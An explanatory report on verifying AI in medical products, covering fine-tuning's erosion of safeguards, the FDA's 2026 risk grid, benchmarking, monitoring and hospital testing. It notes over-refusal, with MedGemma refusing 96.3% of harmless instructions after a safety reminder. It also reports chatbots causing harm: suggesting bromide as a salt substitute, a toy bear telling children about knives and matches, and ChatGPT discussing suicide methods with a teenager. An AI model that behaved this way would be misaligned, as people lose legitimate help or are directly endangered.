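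Vishnubhotla and colleagues found similar trade-offs with SafeLoRA, which pulls the fine-tuned weights back towards the direction that safety training gave them. For a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on maths, the safest setting reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but lowered maths accuracy from 68% to 50%. Another setting reduced harmful answers to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. For Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA worsened both safety and accuracy.

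A company that can't edit the weights can add a reminder or a filter. Nakao and Takemoto reminded the 17 least safe models in their test to behave responsibly, but the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the small MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

Filters are better at stopping harmful requests, but they also block some harmless ones. In Li and colleagues' test, a small version of Llama Guard 3 caught 98.6% of the harmful requests and blocked 7.4% of ordinary clinical questions. At that rate it would block about 74 of the insulin adviser's 1,000 questions a day. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 0.2% of the ordinary questions but missed more than half of the harmful requests.

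### Small open models and large hosted ones

Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none fine-tuned a leading model of late 2026. Fraser and colleagues ran a smaller set on GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model, but they warn against comparing it directly with the open models because customers can see and control little of its fine-tuning process.

Fine-tuning may do less damage to large hosted models, partly because they often start out safer. In Nakao and Takemoto's test, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that weaker initial safeguards led to larger losses. A developer that hosts fine-tuning can also mix in its own safety data, limit the learning rate and rerun its tests on every customer's version. But in 2023, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5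 Turbo, which was also a hosted model. It remains unclear how a current leading model would respond.

The results for small models matter in their own right because the models that companies fine-tune are often small. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose small models because fine-tuning one can be a practical alternative to paying for a larger model. Nakao and Takemoto add that privacy rules often make it hard for hospitals to send patient data to an outside company, which pushes them towards open models they can run themselves.

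None of these papers reports how many products rely on fine-tuning, but Fraser and colleagues call it routine. Clear examples among the products described earlier include YouTube's recommender and OpenAI's shopping guide. OpenAI's hospital products, however, use retrieval, which does not change the model's weights. Better general models may reduce the need for fine-tuning, since developers can do more of the adapting with instructions and retrieved documents.

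### What to test again

Any change to the weights makes a new model for testing purposes. This applies even when a company repeats the same training on the same data, because Fraser and colleagues got noticeably different results from different random seeds. Facts about how the developer built the original model remain true and useful, but measurements of that model's behaviour may not hold for the new one.

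| Developer's evidence | After the product maker fine-tunes the model |
|---|---|
| Origin of the training data, and whether it contained the test questions | Keep it, and check the new data in the same way |
| Dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws | Keep it as a rough guide, unless the new data teach a related skill |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Test again |
| Accuracy and rate of harmful doses | Test again |
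| Judgement when patients contradict the evidence, and consistency between groups of patients | Test again |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Test again, since these studies don't show that it survives |
| Performance of separate filters | Keep the results for user requests, but test again on the new model's answers |
| List of known failures | Keep it, and use it to choose new tests |

The product maker should test refusals with at least two benchmarks, harmful requests from the product's field, and harmless requests that the model ought to answer. The test should use the product's instructions and output format. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because an automatic judge may label nonsense as harmful.

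A product maker that fine-tunes the model can no longer rely on the developer's dose test, in which 37,000 cases without a failure supported a limit of one harmful dose in 10,000 answers. Repeating the test would take clinicians about 3,100 hours at five minutes a case.

The product maker could save most of this time if the developer shared its cases and the clinicians' verdicts. The product maker could then run the fine-tuned model on the same cases and compare the doses. Where the dose hasn't changed, the clinicians' verdict on it still applies. If 2% of the doses changed, clinicians would have to judge only 740 cases, which would take about 62 hours. This works only if the product maker keeps the cases out of its training data. It also checks only the doses, and the advice around them may have changed too.

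The product maker should also use other cases to choose between versions, and run this test on the developer's cases only with the version it intends to release. A model that gives a harmful dose once in 10,000 answers has only about a 2.5% chance of getting through 37,000 cases without giving one. If the product maker tested 20 such versions, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 39%.

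## Grading evaluation by intended use, and uses that stray from it

A product maker that knows which tests to run still has to decide how much evidence its finished product needs. Under the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, that amount would depend on what the product does and what happens when it is wrong. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA says it doesn't communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. So the maker of an insulin adviser can learn from it how the FDA is thinking, but can't rely on it.

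### The two axes

The first axis describes how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it. These invented examples show that one general model could power an insulin product at any of the four.

| Position on the activity axis | An insulin product in that position |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Describes how a patient's glucose changed over the past week |
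| Informational, action-directing | Tells the patient to inject 12 units |
| Action-taking, supervised by a professional | Changes the dose on a connected pump while a clinician oversees it |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Changes the dose on the pump with no clinician involved |

The second axis describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes. Innolitics places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid. It places advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, and advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose, high on the grid, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Among autonomous functions, it rates prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke treatment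 can do far more damage.

Lenz points out that the grid resembles ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability and the severity of harm. The connection is easier to see with the expected harm per answer written out as

P(wrong) × P(acted on, given wrong) × harm if acted on.

The activity axis roughly represents the second factor, since no person has a chance to disregard a bad answer when software acts by itself. The consequences axis represents the third. The grid doesn't include the first factor, how often the software is wrong, so testing has to measure it. The grid indicates how much that measurement matters.

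The FDA would judge a function by its substance. Hall Render reports that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. So an adviser that replies "people with your readings usually take 12 units" is still telling the patient how much to inject.

The software's grade can also depend on who uses it. The FDA is considering whether functions for patients are riskier than functions for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable. It is also considering whether tools are riskier when generalists use them in a specialist's field. Software that measures something or interprets a signal might count as more serious too, even when it doesn't direct anyone's actions, because users often can't check its result.

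Software that decides how urgently someone needs care can do harm by overestimating the urgency as well as by underestimating it. Suppose 1,000 people report chest pain and 50 of them need emergency treatment. An app that sends everyone to hospital misses no emergencies but also sends 950 people who didn't need to go. Hall Render lists the harms of such advice as unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxiety and, over time, less trust in the tool.

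The insulin adviser belongs in the action-directing column, near the severe end. The film recommender is not a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it, but on the same axes it would be directive and almost harmless. A product's position can change. EPRI's assistant for grid alarms, which isn't a medical device either, moved from informing staff towards directing them when the 2026 update added suggested actions to its summaries.

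### Ten things to benchmark

The paper proposes that manufacturers evaluate a device somewhat as medical schools and hospitals evaluate a doctor, with exams first and supervised practice afterwards. The exam stage, called benchmarking, covers ten elements in four groups. The questions in the table apply Innolitics' account of those elements to the insulin adviser.

| Group | Element | What a tester might ask |
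|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Does it notice signs of very low blood sugar and send the patient for help quickly? |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Does it resist attempts to turn it into a general doctor, without refusing proper questions? |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Does it refer the patient to a clinician when the right answer is in dispute? |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Does it know which other medicines affect glucose? |
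| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does it ask about recent injections before giving a dose? |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Does it adjust for kidney function, convert units and question an impossible reading? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can a patient who reads poorly follow the answer? |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Does it give the same dose when the patient rewords the question? |
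| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Is it as accurate for patients with different dialects and levels of literacy? |
| Agentic | Planning and use of tools | Does it notice that the glucose feed has failed, and stop for approval before changing a pump? |

A manufacturer would choose the elements that suit its product's use and risk, so it could skip the last one for an adviser with no tools. Several elements address failures that tests of medical knowledge miss. The forgotten injection falls under gathering information, and a tester could write cases in which the simulated patient mentions it only if asked.

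Manufacturers would have to set their methods and pass marks in advance. The people judging the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Innolitics reports that the same would apply to a language model used as a judge. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, become too easy to separate good products from bad, or fail to represent real patients.

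Evaluation would cover the device as its maker intends to deploy it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to passages of the paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The system prompt, retrieved documents and filters would all be in place during the tests.

Even so, the paper concedes that nobody can test every input. It proposes a relative pass mark. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a manufacturer might compare its device with "a median clinician in practice" instead of a panel. If clinicians and the device are meant to work together, the comparison might use their combined performance.

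The choice of comparator can greatly change how much testing is required. Suppose the median clinician recommends a harmful dose once in 10,000 answers. Showing with 95% confidence that the adviser is at least as good would take about 30,000 failure-free cases, while showing that it meets the limit of one in a million would take about 3 million. A product could therefore pass the relative test and still be 100 times over the absolute limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on what care patients would otherwise have. The median clinician is a reasonable standard for patients who would otherwise see a clinician, but may be too strict for those who would otherwise see no one.

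### Clinical confirmation

A device that passes exams may still fail with real patients, as the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial did. So the FDA proposes a second stage, clinical confirmation, and lists five forms in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure. For the insulin adviser, they might work as follows.

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The manufacturer runs the adviser on messages that patients sent to a clinic in the past. This uses real wording, but nobody can find out how those patients would have answered a follow-up question.
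2. **Shadow deployment.** The adviser receives live messages and calculates doses, which the manufacturer records but keeps out of patient care. The clinic's usual staff continue to set the doses.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors use the adviser while playing people with diabetes. An actor can follow an instruction to leave out the last injection unless the adviser asks.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the adviser's handling of real cases, either knowing or not knowing which answers came from it.
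5. **A prospective study.** Patients use the adviser and researchers follow what happens to them, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Past messages might be enough to evaluate a product that explains glucose charts, so not every device would need a prospective study. The adviser probably needs at least one form of prospective study in which a real person types the information and decides what to do with the answer, because that is when the forgotten injection causes harm. Only patients can reveal omissions that nobody thought of, since actors can test only the known ones.

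The number of cases is harder to settle than the form. A month of shadow deployment at 1,000 answers a day would produce 30,000 answers, enough for the comparison with the median clinician if none is harmful. Clinicians would need 2,500 hours to judge them at five minutes each. Innolitics reports that the FDA accepts that some of these designs may be too small to support the usual statistical conclusions, and asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes. Lenz calls the methods reasonable but also expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the challenge.

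Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Her more serious criticism is that pass marks should come from design inputs (the stated requirements for what the device must do), and the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose answers vary. A manufacturer can write a requirement for a dose, but it is much less clear what the requirement would be for a reply to a worried patient at night.

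### Less evidence before sale, more after it

No test before sale can cover every input, so the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty at that stage if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

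Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a product on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is not neutral, since it has lobbied the FDA for this change since 2024 and sells services to the companies that would benefit, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound. Lenz doubts that the trade will happen. An earlier FDA guidance document also let companies fill some gaps with data collected after sale, and in her experience the agency's device centre has been reluctant to act on that guidance.

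How well monitoring replaces testing depends on the product. Suppose clinicians review a random share f of the adviser's answers and always recognise a harmful one. Each harmful answer then has a chance f of being in the sample, so by the time reviewers see their first, the adviser will on average have given

1/f

harmful answers. With a 1% sample, that is 100 harmful doses. The failure rate changes how long this takes but not the number. If 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful and the adviser gives 1,000 answers a day, reviewers would wait nearly three years on average. For a film recommender the same sampling would be more than adequate.

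The manufacturer can monitor more effectively by choosing what to look at. Reviewers could read every conversation that led to an unusually large change in dose, and the product could ask patients to report low blood sugar or collect readings from a glucose sensor. These outcome data can reveal a harmful dose that looked normal in the conversation. The manufacturer could also start with few patients, so that any fault affects fewer people before someone notices it. Without such measures, replacing evidence before sale with monitoring afterwards mostly leaves patients to discover the faults.

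### Objections to the grid

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the more detailed came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, whose members include both device makers and foundation model providers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but argues that neither manufacturers nor reviewers have a consistent way to place a device on them. The Chamber agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make an output less directive, and it wants the FDA to explain what does, with worked examples from different fields of medicine.

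It also warns against abrupt steps in the burden of proof. If products just below a boundary needed 300 test cases and products just above it needed 30,000, a company would have good reason to design its product to stay below the boundary, even if that made no one safer. The warning reasonably applies to any scheme with a few grades, including the integrity levels. The calculation from tolerable loss has no such steps, because the number of trials rises smoothly with the harm. But it needs estimates of harm and frequency that a new product's maker may not have, and regulators use grades partly because those estimates are uncertain.

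Third, the Chamber objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default. It argues that an app that collects information for a patient's next appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is reasonable, and the insulin adviser is the riskier kind. The Chamber would also drop the word "competency", because success at defined tasks doesn't show that a product has general, human-like ability.

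Covington notes that the FDA says evidence could increase with risk, but doesn't say how much evidence it would want for any region of the grid. This may be the largest gap. The maker of the insulin adviser could tell that its product is near the top of the grid but not whether it needs 300 cases, 30,000 or 3 million. The FDA also doesn't explain how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device, or which functions count as devices. The Chamber would leave the classes unchanged and use the grid only to decide on risk controls and evidence.

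Clinicians and patients want somewhat different things. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants doctors to stay in charge. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist and not make decisions autonomously. This would leave little room for the far end of the activity axis, where AI acts on its own. Utah is already piloting autonomous prescribing. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* mentions an article in which an AMA leader addressed the pilot.

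Patients have asked for more say after AI medical devices are released. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, patient advocate Grace Cordovano argued that patients are end users of these devices and need a structured way to give feedback, MedTech Dive reported. She cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know when AI was involved in their care. When the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said manufacturers should do that reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to keep to its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive.

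The scheme may also leave out some patients. Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, criticizes the paper for never mentioning neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. A manufacturer could include them under subgroup performance, but it would have to think of doing so.

### Uses that nobody intended

Grading by intended use assumes that the product has an intended use and that people keep to it. The FDA regulates a product as a medical device because of its medical purpose, not because it contains a language model. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose may never be placed on the grid, even if many people ask it about their health.

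In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and stated that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People with worrying symptoms will still use it to decide whether they need a doctor, and that statement does not protect them if the advice is wrong. The evaluation of its emergency advice described earlier tested this use.

BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) reports that a man asked ChatGPT for a substitute for sodium chloride (table salt), and it suggested sodium bromide, which is poisonous if eaten regularly. He followed the suggestion and was admitted to hospital weeks later with bromide poisoning (bromism). When his clinicians repeated the question, ChatGPT suggested bromide again without a warning. They never saw his original conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what he had asked. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses,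 such as cleaning, so the answer was dangerous only because he wanted to eat it. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

A product maker can also choose an unsuitable use. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations it also discussed sexual topics. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, yet the toy gave younger children access to a model behind that service. A test of GPT-4o with adult users would have missed the problem, since telling an adult how to light a match is harmless.

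OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, with public weights in 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the model's transcripts. Of those inventions, 38% were harmful, for example by adding violence that nobody had mentioned. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk domains, but the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that some 30,000 clinicians were using a transcription tool that the company Nabla had based on it. Nabla had adapted the model for medical language, so the tool's error rate may have been different. Nabla also deleted the original recordings, so doctors could not compare a suspicious note with what the patient had said.

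OpenAI released newer transcription models with lower error rates in March 2025, but it couldn't withdraw Whisper because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. Tools that only take notes may fall outside the FDA's definition of a medical device. Crowell & Moring advises makers of documentation software to reconsider whether their product falls outside that definition if it also generates clinical content.

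### Conversations that drift

A use can also stray within a single conversation. Arnold & Porter note that a conversational tool may begin with general information and gradually become more directive. A patient might first ask how insulin works, then why her glucose is high tonight, and then whether four more units would help. Each step seems small, but answering the last question means advising her on a dose.

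Small chances accumulate over many replies. If each reply had a 2% chance of turning into an instruction, and the replies were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 did so would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

A test with one question and one answer would report 2%. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess devices over realistic conversations.

Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade in long ones. On the day it was published, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. According to their complaint, he began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and over several months it came to discuss methods of suicide with him.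 A developer that graded his use by its original purpose would have classified it as schoolwork. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

The AMA would handle such cases by looking at what a chatbot produces instead of what its maker says it is for. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the association wants FDA review when a chatbot's output functions as clinical care rather than general information. This would allow the FDA to review general chatbots. But the same chatbot gives both kinds of answer, so someone would still have to decide how much clinical care it must provide before the whole product needs review.

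### What developers' policies forbid

Developers try to control stray uses through the terms their customers accept. The three largest approached medical uses differently in 2025.

| Developer | Rule in 2025 | Effect on the insulin adviser |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional, and no automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine and critical infrastructure without human review | A clinician would have to be involved |
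| Anthropic | For medical guidance to consumers, a qualified professional must review the output first, and users must know that AI was involved | A clinician would have to approve each dose |
| Google, for its Gemini API | No use in clinical practice, for medical advice, or in any way that requires approval from a medical-device regulator | The product could not use the API under these terms |

If the adviser's maker followed Anthropic's rule literally, clinicians would have to review 1,000 doses a day, which would take about ten people working full time. The rule would make the adviser safer if the clinicians reviewed the doses properly, but it would also remove most of the reason for building the adviser.

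The policies also have gaps. Anthropic's rule excluded general wellness advice, including nutrition, and a question about replacing table salt could easily fall under that exclusion. OpenAI's rule applied to the people using its services, while ChatGPT itself kept answering health questions.

There is little evidence on enforcement. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, but only after PIRG had published what the bear said. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, then resumed within weeks after what the company described as a safety review. The case shows that a developer can cut off a customer quickly once it knows about a problem. It also suggests that OpenAI had not detected the problem itself, although the bear's conversations passed through its API.

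Uses that stray from the intended one are hard to detect. A developer may see millions of requests about insulin, most of them harmless questions from students, nurses and patients. The developer can seldom tell from a single request whether a person will check the answer or a pump will act on it. When people run the model from downloaded weights, the developer doesn't see their requests at all.

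A usage policy can also serve as a legal defence. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that the harm resulted from Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, which broke its terms of use. However a court rules on that argument, a policy that a company enforces mainly after someone has been hurt is a poor substitute for verification. For the policy to count as an assumption about how the model is used, the developer would have to check that customers follow it.

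### Grading each request

If nobody can predict a product's uses, a developer or product maker could have a small, cheap model estimate the stakes of each request as it arrives. A question about films would get an immediate answer, while a question about insulin would go to a stronger model, which might consult a medical source, have its answer checked or refer the user to a person. AI safety researchers call the money, time or ability given up for safety measures the "safety tax". Grading by request would concentrate that tax on the few requests where a mistake could do serious harm.

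Checking only high-stakes requests can save a lot of money. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's requests are high-stakes, roughly the share of ChatGPT messages about healthcare, and careful checking costs 10 cents an answer. Checking only those requests cuts the average cost per request from 10 cents to half a cent. If the grader also flags 2% of the trivial requests by mistake, the average rises only to about 0.7 cents.

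Grading by request also catches some dangers that grading by product misses. A viewer might tell the film recommender that she has just injected insulin, feels shaky and wants something short to watch. The product is trivial, but shakiness can be a sign of dangerously low blood sugar, so a good grader would interrupt the search for a film.

Developers already route some requests to different models based on their content. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would begin to send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before answering. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 also sort individual requests, but they are designed to detect misuse. Clinical questions they wrongly flagged went to a weaker model, even though a patient may need a stronger one.

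The main weakness is that a high-stakes request graded as trivial gets the least checking of all. Let m be the share of high-stakes requests that the grader misses, u the rate of harmful answers without the extra checks, and v the rate with them. The overall rate for high-stakes requests is then

m · u + (1 − m) · v.

Suppose extra checks reduce harmful answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. If the grader misses 1% of high-stakes requests, the rate across all high-stakes requests is about 11 in 1,000,000, and 10 of those 11 harmful answers come from requests that skipped the checks. Perfect checks would lower the rate only to 10 in 1,000,000. Even then, the grader could miss no more than 1 in 1,000 high-stakes requests if the limit is 1 harmful answer in 1,000,000.

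About 3,000 high-stakes test requests without a miss would support that figure, which is far less work than testing 3 million doses. But the test requests have to resemble the ones that graders get wrong in practice, which don't look dangerous. The question about replacing sodium chloride, for example, reads like chemistry homework. The missed requests may also be harder to answer, because the model lacks the same fact that would have alerted the grader, such as the plan to eat the bromide. In that case u is higher for them than for high-stakes requests in general.

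A product maker can make the grader more cautious, but it will then raise more false alarms. If catching nearly every serious request meant flagging 30% of trivial ones, the average cost in the example would rise to about 3.4 cents, still a third of the cost of checking everything. Users would notice the delays, though, and some might learn to leave out the words that cause them. The grader also needs to read the whole conversation, because it can't tell from "would four more help?" alone whether a request is serious.

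Grading by request suits general chatbots best, because they have no narrower purpose to grade. It adds little to the insulin adviser, where nearly every request is serious and a grader could only lower the standard by mistake. A product maker can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum level of checking based on the intended use and letting the grader raise it, but not lower it, for a particular request.

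## Who has the means and the incentive to verify

All of these schemes depend on someone who has the means to do the work and a reason to do it well. The evidence on means comes mostly from US hospitals, because they have answered surveys for several years about how they test their AI.

### How many hospitals test their AI

In 2023, 65% of a sample of more than 2,400 hospitals used AI or other predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of those users, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive, citing the office, reports that 82% of users that year checked accuracy, 74% checked for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored the tools after introducing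 them.

Testing has probably become more common, but the 2024 figures make it look more thorough than it is. ASTP notes that fewer hospitals did these checks for most or all of their models, so a hospital could count as a tester after checking one model out of ten. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several entities were accountable for evaluation, which could mean careful oversight or that each entity leaves the work to the others.

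The surveys also provide little evidence about language models. They cover how hospitals test predictive AI, such as a model that scores each patient's risk of getting worse. A hospital can compare those scores with what later happened. Even *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which studies generative AI, measures local evaluation only for predictive tools. Yet generative AI is now the more common of the two, as the title of *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* states.

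Hospitals with more resources test their AI more. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, local testing in 2023 was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a multi-hospital system. The researchers suggest that other hospitals may skip testing because of cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, or a belief that nobody requires it. Only half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals.

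Size by itself may not be the main obstacle. In the study of generative AI adoption, after adjustment for other hospital characteristics, members of a hospital system reported about 0.9 more predictive uses (out of seven) and about 0.4 more generative uses (out of eight) than independent hospitals. Bed numbers and critical access status made no clear difference. These results concern adoption, not testing, but they suggest that a small hospital can do much more when it shares staff and software with others.

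Skipping the local test can be a serious mistake. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. An outside test found that it had a 63% chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, far below the advertised performance. Guessing would give 50%.

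### What a local test costs

Published figures on the cost of verification are scarce and mostly old. *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017) reported that one health system spent $217,138 to validate a kidney-disease prediction tool and fit it into clinical work. It estimated that repeating this at every US multi-hospital system would cost $38.8 million, much of it for redundant work. Clinicians' time has not become cheaper since then, although installing software has.

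Ruling out a serious error rate above 1% in a language model takes 299 failure-free cases. At the five minutes a case and $200 an hour assumed earlier, that is roughly $5,000 of clinicians' time. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 costs about $50,000. A hospital has to pay this for each tool and again for each important update, and a small hospital pays as much as a large one, though it treats far fewer patients.

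A small hospital may also have too few patients for a useful test, whatever it spends. Suppose it sees 20 cases of sepsis a year and a detection tool catches all of them. By the earlier calculation, the tool's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. A hospital system with 1,000 cases and no misses could rule out a miss rate above 0.3%.

No comparable survey of utilities appears to exist, but many of them are small too. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. A utility testing an alarm assistant has one advantage over a hospital, since it can replay years of recorded alarms and use a program to check whether the summaries leave any out. But a small utility's log contains few of the cases that matter most, real emergencies.

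### Hospitals and vendors each point to the other

Provider groups argued in October comments to the FDA that technology companies should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (AHA News, 2026) reports that the American Hospital Association was among the groups that sent recommendations.

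The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says that hospitals keep assessing the models they use but can't easily find flaws in a system whose workings they can't see. It adds that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many of these have not deployed it for that reason. The association wants the FDA to set standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and a duty to keep users informed. It also asks for training and possible grants, so it expects hospitals to do some of the work.

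However, the association doesn't want these standards to cover administrative tools or clinical decision support, meaning software whose recommendations a clinician reviews independently. If the FDA agreed, hospitals would have to test many language-model products themselves or trust the clinician's review. That review may be worth very little, as the example of the nurse who approves every dose showed.

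Device makers resist new duties. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, their main US trade group, told the FDA in response to its 2025 request that existing quality rules provide robust ways to validate designs and monitor products after sale. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association added that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring. This is doubtful, because a locked model can perform worse when the patients it is used on change. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked that industry and standards bodies help write the evaluation methods. CTA, the trade association for consumer technology, wants the FDA to check first whether existing oversight covers generative AI devices.

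RAPS reported that panel members at the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting had already disagreed about whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, and that some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine.

The hospitals have the better argument about hidden defects, but by "developers" they mostly mean the companies that sell them devices. The maker of the insulin adviser may be a company of 30 people that rents its model and can inspect it no better than a hospital can. Moving the duty to verify from the hospital to that company brings it closer to someone with the means to do it, but the company itself may not have them.

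### How a rule for deployers alone can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a regulator who sets a standard for the finished product and leaves the rest to the companies can make products less safe than they would be with no rule.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to b₀, and the deployer then raises it to b₁, which can't be lower than b₀. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share d of this revenue and the deployer receives the rest. Each pays for its own work, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount it adds. Their payoffs are

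developer: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

deployer: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)².

Suppose r = 2, the developer and deployer share revenue equally (d = 1/2), and c₀ = c₁ = 1. The deployer moves last, so we solve for its choice first. Each extra unit of safety earns it 1, and its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it adds 0.5 regardless of what the developer has done. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company's payoff is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

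Now suppose a regulator requires deployers to reach at least 0.8, below the 1.0 that products already reach. A deployer that wants to sell anything must then reach 0.8 even if the developer adds nothing. The developer can therefore invest nothing and still collect half the revenue on 0.8 units, for a payoff of 0.8. That is more than the 0.75 it gets by investing, so it stops. The deployer does all the work to reach 0.8 and goes no further, because more safety would cost more than it earns. Safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and the deployer's payoff falls to 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16.

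If the regulator also requires the developer to add at least 0.5, the developer can no longer save money this way, and safety returns to 1.0. The table also includes two stricter rules.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for deployer | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
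| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a minimum for the deployer alone reduces safety only if it lies between 0.75 and 1.0. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer earns more by contributing. A higher minimum raises safety, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes almost all the profit. In the last row, the rules make products safer and both companies richer. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its work but gets only half the resulting revenue, so both do too little. When rules bind both companies, each can invest knowing that the other will too.

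Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum safety level for deployers will backfire and reduce safety whenever, without regulation, the developer would have invested in safety and the deployer would have made a profit. They also simulate a market with three deployers, in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. A minimum for deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three markets. A minimum for the developer alone raised it slightly in all three, and minimums for both worked best.

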